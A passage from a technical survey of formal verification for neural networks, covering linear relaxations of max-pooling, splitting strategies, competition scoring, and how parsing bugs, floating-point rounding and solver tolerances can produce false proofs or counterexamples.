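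The encoding of a maximum is sensitive to its constants for the same reason. If both inputs lie between 0 and 1 and a translator uses a shared constant M, the relaxation becomes y ≤ (x₁ + x₂ + M)/2. With M = 10, this allows y = 5 when both inputs are 0, unless the query also includes the constraint y ≤ 1.

### The bounds in CNN-Abs

Planet's limit is the tightest possible when all inputs have the same range, but it can be loose otherwise. Ostrovsky and colleagues developed better limits for CNN-Abs, their tool that verifies convolutional networks by cutting connections. For a constant λ, they use

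y ≤ λ + Σ max(uᵢ − λ, 0)·(xᵢ − lᵢ)/(uᵢ − lᵢ),

where the sum runs over all inputs in the window. They apply it twice, with λ equal to the largest lower bound and then to the smallest upper bound that is not below it. The limit is valid because the term for the winning input already lifts λ to at least that input's value, and the other terms are never negative.

A third limit concerns the input with the largest upper bound. Call its bounds l and u, and let s be the second-largest upper bound in the window. Then

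y ≤ s + (u − s)(x − l)/(u − l),

which rises from s to u as x goes from l to u.

For x₁ between 0 and 4 and x₂ between 1 and 3, these formulas give y ≤ 0.75x₁ + x₂ and y ≤ 3 + 0.25x₁. The table compares the largest outputs that the relaxations allow.

| x₁ | x₂ | True maximum | One binary variable per input | Planet, with y ≤ 4 | CNN-Abs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2.5 |
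| 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3.5 |

For two inputs in a box, the CNN-Abs limits describe the convex hull exactly. For larger windows, Ostrovsky and colleagues prove that these limits are at least as tight as a combination of those from Planet, DeepPoly and CNN-Cert.

They illustrate the gain with a small network that adds two overlapping maxima. The kernel (1, −1) reproduces their figures. Let x₁ and x₂ lie between −1 and 1, and x₃ and x₄ between −2 and 2. The convolution computes

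v₁ = x₁ − x₂, v₂ = x₂ − x₃, v₃ = x₃ − x₄,

and the output is y = max(v₁, v₂) + max(v₂, v₃). The older limits give y ≤ 7, no better than interval arithmetic. The third limit gives 2.5 + v₂/6 for the first maximum and 3.5 + v₃/8 for the second, so

y ≤ 6 + v₂/6 + v₃/8 = 6 + x₂/6 − x₃/24 − x₄/8 ≤ 6.5.

The improvement comes from the shared input x₃, which raises v₃ when it lowers v₂. The true maximum of y is 6, so both y < 6.75 and y < 6.25 hold. With the new limits, a solver could prove the first without a split but would still need one to prove the second.

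In the experiments, CNN-Abs and Marabou each attempted 900 robustness queries on three digit classifiers with max-pooling, with a limit of one hour per query. CNN-Abs solved 573 and Marabou solved 506. On the queries that both tools solved, CNN-Abs took 15.7 per cent less time on average.

This comparison does not show how much the new limits helped, because CNN-Abs also simplifies the network and no run used the limits alone. Of its 526 proofs, 147 came from the initial bound computation, before the tool had solved any simplified network, and another 349 came from the first simplified network it tried. The old limits might have been enough for some or all of the 147, so even those proofs are not evidence for the new limits.

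### One plane above and one below

Verifiers based on bound propagation usually keep only one linear upper bound and one linear lower bound for each unit. For max(x₁, x₂) with inputs between 0 and 1, valid upper bounds include x₁ + x₂, 1, and (x₁ + x₂ + 1)/2. A linear program could use all three together, but these verifiers must choose a single bound.

A natural criterion is the volume between the bound and the true function, but here it cannot decide. The average height of a plane over a box is its height at the centre, which is 1 for all three. Yet they lead to different results, depending on what the network does next:

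| Upper bound on the maximum y | Resulting bound on y | Resulting bound on y − x₁ − x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ + x₂ | 2 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (x₁ + x₂ + 1)/2 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

*Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions* (2026) notes that relaxations optimal for one unit may not give the tightest bound on the output.

*Tightening Robustness Verification of MaxPool-based Neural Networks via Minimizing the Over-Approximation Zone* (2022) seeks the tightest linear bounds for each max-pooling unit. MaxLin (2024) chooses the upper bound that is tightest for a block of layers. In its tests, it produced tighter results than four earlier methods, with maximum gains ranging from 40 per cent over 3DCertify to 111 per cent over CNN-Cert. It also certified more images in less time than early versions of α,β-CROWN, which suggests that a good relaxation of max-pooling can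 help more than many splits.

A later paper, *CAPM*, reports that its method achieved a verification bound of 98 per cent under favourable conditions, compared with 76 per cent for PRIMA, which relaxes groups of units jointly, and 73 per cent for DeepPoly. It was also 40 times as fast as PRIMA and 20 times as fast as DeepPoly. All these methods are incomplete when used alone, but a complete verifier can use their bounds in its search.

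### Does the verifier split the maximum?

A search is complete only if it can eventually remove the relaxation error of every unit, including the max-pooling units. Consider two overlapping windows,

y₁ = max(x₁, x₂) and y₂ = max(x₁, x₂, x₃),

with all inputs between 0 and 1. The second maximum is never smaller than the first, so y₁ − y₂ is never positive. But even the tightest relaxation of each unit allows y₁ = 1 and y₂ = 0.5 when all inputs are 0.5, a difference of 0.5. Suppose the property is y₁ − y₂ < 0.25. A verifier that relaxes maxima and splits only ReLUs has nothing to split here, so it can never prove the property.

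Splitting on which input is the maximum of the first window solves the problem. If y₁ = x₁, then y₂ ≥ x₁ implies y₁ − y₂ ≤ 0, and the other case is symmetric. Planet and Marabou split this way. Rewriting the maximum with ReLUs also works, because a split on ReLU(x₁ − x₂) determines which input is larger.

A verifier can also split the range of an input, as GenBaB does for products. Shi and colleagues designed GenBaB for general nonlinear functions, including ones with several inputs. Cutting both x₁ and x₂ at 0.5 creates four boxes. In two of them, one input is certain to be the maximum of the first window. In the other two, the inputs have the same range, now half as wide, and the largest gap between the relaxation and the true maximum falls from 0.5 to 0.25. As with products, further cuts shrink the gap but don't eliminate it. They will eventually prove a property that holds with some margin,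 such as y₁ − y₂ < 0.25, but the splitting may never end for a property that holds with no margin, such as y₁ − y₂ ≤ 0.

It is not clear which of these treatments α,β-CROWN uses. Its developers list max-pooling among the functions supported by its bound library, auto_LiRPA. The library handles splits on ReLUs with one algorithm and splits on general nonlinear functions with GenBaB, and it can also produce an MILP formulation. These features make a complete treatment possible, but in describing them the developers do not say that the verifier splits max-pooling units during its search. A user who needs a guaranteed verdict can avoid this uncertainty by rewriting each maximum as a tree of ReLUs, though the tree has a looser relaxation.

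The competition does not require completeness. According to Ladner and colleagues, a correct answer earns 10 points, an incorrect one costs 150, and "unknown" scores zero, so a tool that only relaxes max-pooling loses nothing beyond the instances it leaves open. Four of the 2026 benchmarks contain max-pooling:

| Benchmark | Task | Instances | Other difficulties |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGGNet16 | Image classification | 18 | 138 million parameters |
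| Traffic Signs Recognition | Road sign classification | 45 | Sign activations |
| CCTSDB | Object detection | 39 | Clipping, residual connections |
| Collins Aerospace | Object detection | 6 | Squaring, 1.2 million inputs |

Support for max-pooling is uneven. CORA and Bright, which placed sixth and seventh overall, entered none of the four benchmarks, and Bright handles only networks with ReLU activations. The benchmarks are also a poor measure of how well a tool handles max-pooling, because each includes another source of difficulty. In VGGNet16, difficulty varies even within one network, since some properties allow a single pixel to change and others allow all 150,528 input values to change. Changing one pixel affects only a few pooling windows in the early layers, so for most windows in those layers, which input is largest is fixed before the search begins.

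## Does the translated query still describe the network that is deployed?

An exact verifier's verdict on a query applies to the deployed network only if the query and the network agree. They can disagree for three reasons. First, the translator may parse a layer or simplify the network incorrectly. Second, the query uses real numbers, while the deployed network rounds after nearly every operation. Third, the solver accepts solutions that slightly violate the constraints.

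Users can notice an error more easily when the verifier returns a counterexample than when it returns a proof of safety. A counterexample is an input, so the user can run the network on it and see whether the property fails. A proof of safety comes with no such input, so testing exposes a false proof only if it finds a counterexample that the verifier missed. Failing to find one does not show that the proof is correct.

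### Misread layers

The auto_LiRPA library, which α,β-CROWN uses to compute its bounds, used to assume that the stride of average pooling always equals the width of the pooling window. Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, found that it gave wrong bounds without warning when the two differed. The library's developers have since fixed the error.

A small example shows how this can produce a false proof. With six inputs, windows of three and a stride of 2, average pooling computes

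(x₁ + x₂ + x₃)/3 and (x₃ + x₄ + x₅)/3.

If the translator takes the stride to be 3, the second output becomes (x₄ + x₅ + x₆)/3. Both versions have two outputs, so nothing crashes. Suppose x₃ lies between 0 and 1, all other inputs lie between 0.9 and 1, and the property is that the second output is at least 0.8. With the wrong stride, the second output is never below 0.9, so the solver reports that the property is proved. In the deployed network, the second output can be as low as (0 + 0.9 + 0.9)/3 = 0.6.

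Zhou and colleagues found the error by training small networks with known counterexamples. For each counterexample, they picked an input near the edge of the allowed region and trained the network to mislabel it while resisting attacks elsewhere in the region. They kept only those that strong attacks failed to find, even with 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps each. This left 206 counterexamples in 26 networks, and a verifier that reports a proof for any of them is wrong.

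The verifiers tested were α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT, PyRAT and two versions of Marabou. The table gives the number of false proofs on six of the networks. "Units" and "inputs" are two settings of the same tool, the first splitting on the phases of units and the second on the input region.

| Network | Hidden counterexamples | α,β-CROWN, units | α,β-CROWN, inputs | NeuralSAT, units | NeuralSAT, inputs | Marabou 2023 |
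|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average pooling, ε = 0.2, 3 channels | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Average pooling, ε = 0.5, 1 channel | 9 | 9 | 6 | 9 | 3 | 0 |
| Average pooling, ε = 0.5, 3 channels | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hyperbolic tangent, 3 channels | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Vision transformer, 1 channel | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Vision transformer, 3 channels | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

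PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou gave no false proofs, though neither could read the transformers. The cause of Marabou's 2023 errors is unknown, but its developers suspect the connection to Gurobi, which also gave wrong answers on transformers in that year's competition.

α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT made the same mistake because both use auto_LiRPA. Comparing their verdicts, a common way to check verifiers, would have made the false proofs look more trustworthy. The third row is a warning too. A tool can misread a layer and still give no false proof on a network that contains it.

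Errors can also enter before the translator reads the file. George, Cruden and colleagues (2026) point out in *TorchLean* that some exporters run the network once and record the operations. If the program brightens dark images before classifying them and the recorded run used a bright image, the exported file leaves out the brightening step. The verifier then analyses a network that handles dark images differently from the deployed one.

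### What the competition can detect

The annual competition now includes problems with known answers. Every instance in its 2025 version of SoundnessBench has a counterexample, so Kaulen and colleagues treat an "unsatisfiable" verdict there as a likely bug. Another benchmark, SAT ReLU, encodes 100 logic puzzles as networks, half of them solvable. Both benchmarks use few layer types. According to Ladner and colleagues, the 2026 version of SoundnessBench contains standard operations such as convolutions, fully connected layers and ReLUs. They do not list average pooling, so the benchmark would probably not have exposed the stride error.

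On most other instances, nobody knows the right answer in advance. When tools disagree, the one that claims a violation must produce a valid counterexample. A tool that reports a false proof therefore loses points only if a competitor finds a counterexample.

SobolBox, a 2026 entrant, estimates the range of a network's outputs by sampling and optimization, and reports "unsatisfiable" if the estimate contains no violation. Its developer says these verdicts are not proofs. SobolBox gave 204 of them in the regular track, and the organizers recorded only two incorrect results or missing counterexamples for the tool. Most of the 204 may well be right, but the scoring treats them like proofs.

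### Comparing outputs after simplification

A user can test a simplification by running the original and simplified networks on the same inputs. In *SlimONNX*, Ma reports running this test on more than 100 models from the 23 benchmark suites of the 2024 competition. The reported success rate of 100 per cent means that the tool processed every model without crashing. Every simplified model also ran in ONNX Runtime, a standard program for running ONNX files.

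Neither result shows that the simplified networks compute the same function. To check this, Ma compared outputs on ten random inputs for the models that came with test data, and all of them passed. The test allowed a difference of 0.000001 plus 0.001 per cent of the output, or about 0.0001 for an output of 10.

Ma also describes an error that this test would have missed. Folding batch normalization mixed 32-bit and 64-bit numbers, which changed outputs by about 0.00000001. Some models then failed verification, and the cause took days to trace. Ten random inputs can also miss large errors. If a translator treats ReLU6 as an ordinary ReLU, the outputs differ only when some unit's input exceeds 6, which may not happen in any of the ten runs.

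A finite set of test inputs can completely check a fold of affine layers. Two affine maps of n inputs are equal everywhere if they agree on the all-zero input and on the n inputs that contain a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. The output for the all-zero input gives the constants, and the other outputs then give the weights. The all-zero input alone is enough to reveal the padding error from the earlier example.

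### Rounding in the deployed network

Most networks run in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, which stores 24 binary digits of each number. The number 2²⁴ + 1 needs 25 digits, so the computer rounds it to 2²⁴. As a result,

(2²⁴ + 1) − 2²⁴ = 0, but (2²⁴ − 2²⁴) + 1 = 1.

Both are 1 in real arithmetic and in 64-bit arithmetic. A convolution adds many terms, in an order that depends on the hardware, the software library and the number of images processed at once.

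Folding changes the rounding too. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits, a convolution multiplies x by 1.11, and a normalization multiplies the result by 1.11 again. For x = 3, the separate layers give 3.33 and then 3.6963, which rounds to 3.70. The folded weight is 1.2321, which rounds to 1.23, so the folded layer outputs 3.69. If the property requires at least 3.695, the separate layers and the exact value of 3.6963 satisfy it, but the folded layer violates it. Deployment software often merges layers for speed, so the deployed network may be folded even if the verified file keeps the layers separate.

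A safety margin can cover such differences. If rounding changes an output by at most 0.001, it is enough to prove that the exact output stays at least 0.001 on the safe side of the limit. But the 0.001 must be a proven bound on the rounding error in deployment, and that error is not always small.

Jia and Rinard showed in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) that rounding can invalidate a verifier's robustness guarantee. In *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025), Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity proved that correct bounds on the exact output need not contain the output of the deployed network. They also tested eight verifiers on deliberately altered copies of a digit classifier with the same 4,804-ReLU architecture as the one described earlier. One copy classified 98.11 per cent of test images correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11 per cent in 32-bit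 arithmetic. Others behaved differently depending on the order of additions. In one case, processing ten images at a time instead of one switched the behaviour.

All eight verifiers missed the manipulation that depends on precision on at least some images, and all missed the hardest of those that depend on order. Szász and colleagues designed these networks to mislead verifiers, so the results do not indicate how often proofs fail for ordinary networks. The results matter most to a user who verifies a network from a supplier that might have tampered with it.

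Interval arithmetic covers the deployed network's output if it uses the same precision, rounding rules and order of operations. This requires the network to always compute in one known order, but parallel hardware often doesn't. Integer arithmetic avoids this problem because integer sums are the same in any order, as long as they don't overflow. Jia and Rinard suggest verifying quantized networks for this reason.

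### When the solver accepts a small violation

As with padded max-pooling, an MILP solver may accept a binary variable that is only very close to 0 or 1. Take the ReLU constraint y ≤ u·a with u = 1,000,000. In the zero phase a should be 0, which forces y = 0. If the solver accepts a = 0.000001 instead, the constraint becomes

y ≤ 1,000,000 × 0.000001 = 1.

The unit can output 1 when the real ReLU outputs 0. If the network's output is 0.5 − y and the property is that this output stays positive, the solver can report a violation with output −0.5, while the real network outputs 0.5. With u = 10, the same inaccuracy would let y rise only to 0.00001. Tight constants therefore make the encoding more reliable as well as faster to solve.

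The false counterexamples that Bunel and colleagues traced to large big-M constants came from CollisionDetection, the vehicle-collision benchmark. Its network has six inputs, a layer of 40 units, max-pooling, a layer of 19 units and two outputs. The benchmark's 500 properties come from a search for the largest region in which a prediction stays the same, so some are only just true or false.

Bunel and colleagues compared four MILP variants. Three solved a pure feasibility problem, checking whether the output can be zero or less, and stopped at the first solution. All three returned false counterexamples on some properties. The fourth minimized the output and stopped only when it found a negative value. It solved all 500 properties correctly.

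The likely reason is that a solution with an output of exactly 0 has no margin, so a tiny error in a constraint can make it false. Minimizing the output pushes the solver towards solutions that violate the property clearly. The solver's tolerance remains, however, so a solution with a slightly negative output could still be false.

An invalid counterexample is not evidence that the property holds. Bunel and colleagues also gave the network to Gurobi directly, without writing a big-M encoding themselves. Gurobi returned invalid counterexamples too, but its verdict was still correct because the property was false in every case.

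Numerical errors in a solver can produce false proofs as well. Szász and colleagues ran their verifiers on an older network manipulated to trigger such errors. Three of the verifiers missed the manipulation, including MIPVerify by Tjeng and colleagues, but those that rely on bound propagation alone did not miss it.

### Running the counterexample

Running the original network on a reported counterexample exposes a false one, whether it came from a misread layer, rounding or a solver's tolerance. The network should be the deployed version, since a simplified file may contain the same error as the query. If the counterexample is false, the verifier can keep searching with tighter constants or report "unknown".

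Even this check needs a rule for borderline cases. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that missed the specification by a small tolerance, so two contradictory answers could both count as correct. Suppose a network computes y = 1 − x for x between 0 and 1, and a violation means y ≤ −0.00005. No allowed input violates the property, so a proof that the property holds is correct. But if the checker allows an input error of 0.0001, x = 1.0001 gives y = −0.0001 and passes as a counterexample.

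The 2026 rules therefore allow no tolerance on the input. The organizers run each counterexample in one fixed version of ONNX Runtime and sort the results into three groups:

- If the output violates the property exactly, the counterexample is correct and overrides any tool that claimed a proof.
- If the output misses a violation by at most 0.0001, the tool still earns full points, but other tools lose none for claiming a proof.
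- Otherwise the counterexample is incorrect.

Ladner and colleagues call this a compromise. The reference program also rounds, so a counterexample very close to the limit may be valid in one version of the software and invalid in another.

### Proof certificates

A proof certificate lets a separate program check each step of a proof, so it can catch a false one. In the network with two ReLUs solved by hand earlier, the triangle constraints add up to −z ≤ 4. Adding the negated property, z ≤ −5, gives 0 ≤ −1, which is impossible. The certificate only has to list the number by which to multiply each constraint. The checker then multiplies and adds, in exact fractions if necessary, without searching. It must also confirm the bounds −4 and 4 on which the triangles depend. If the solver split the query, the certificate needs one such contradiction for each branch, and the checker confirms that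 the branches cover every phase.

Marabou's certificates cover the solver's reasoning from the query onward. They can therefore expose a solver that wrongly declares a query unsatisfiable because of a numerical error. They leave several things unchecked:

- whether the translator read the layers and their settings correctly
- whether any folding before the query was valid
- whether the constraints express the property that the user meant
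- whether the deployed network's rounding changes the answer.

In the average-pooling example, the misread query has no solution. A solver could correctly certify this, but the conclusion would still be false for the real network.

Certificates are also tied to the verifier that produces them, as Zhou and colleagues note, so Marabou's certificates can't be used to check other tools' verdicts. The competition does not yet require certificates, but Ladner and colleagues describe requiring proofs for "unsatisfiable" verdicts as a longer-term goal.

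### One definition for running and proving

TorchLean is a framework for writing neural networks in Lean, a programming language that also checks mathematical proofs. The user defines a network once, and TorchLean turns it into a graph in which every operation has a formal definition. The graph can be evaluated with real numbers, 32-bit numbers or intervals. Lean checks certificates against this same graph, so the resulting theorem is about the definition that the user can run.

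This removes the export step for networks written in TorchLean, but not for networks from elsewhere. For competition benchmarks, a Python program outside Lean converts the ONNX file and the property. If that program misreads a stride, Lean receives the wrong graph and checks the proof against it. The proofs also don't cover the fast code for graphics processors. George and colleagues explicitly assume that this code agrees with the formal definitions, and a user can test that assumption.

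TorchLean can reproduce 32-bit rounding bit for bit, but this is slow. In one experiment, a step in refining a neural controller took about 1,212 seconds with the formal 32-bit arithmetic and 0.015 seconds in ordinary Python.

Its verification methods are also weaker than those of specialized tools. On 30 instances with fully connected digit classifiers, the bounds computed in Lean proved six properties, while an external program proved 13. The external results count as checked only after Lean has replayed them. Even the six proofs require some trust in floating-point arithmetic, because the test used Lean's fast built-in floating-point numbers, whose operations its proof checker cannot verify. George and colleagues are still working on a branch-and-bound search inside Lean, so for now users who need one have to run it in an external verifier and have Lean check the result.
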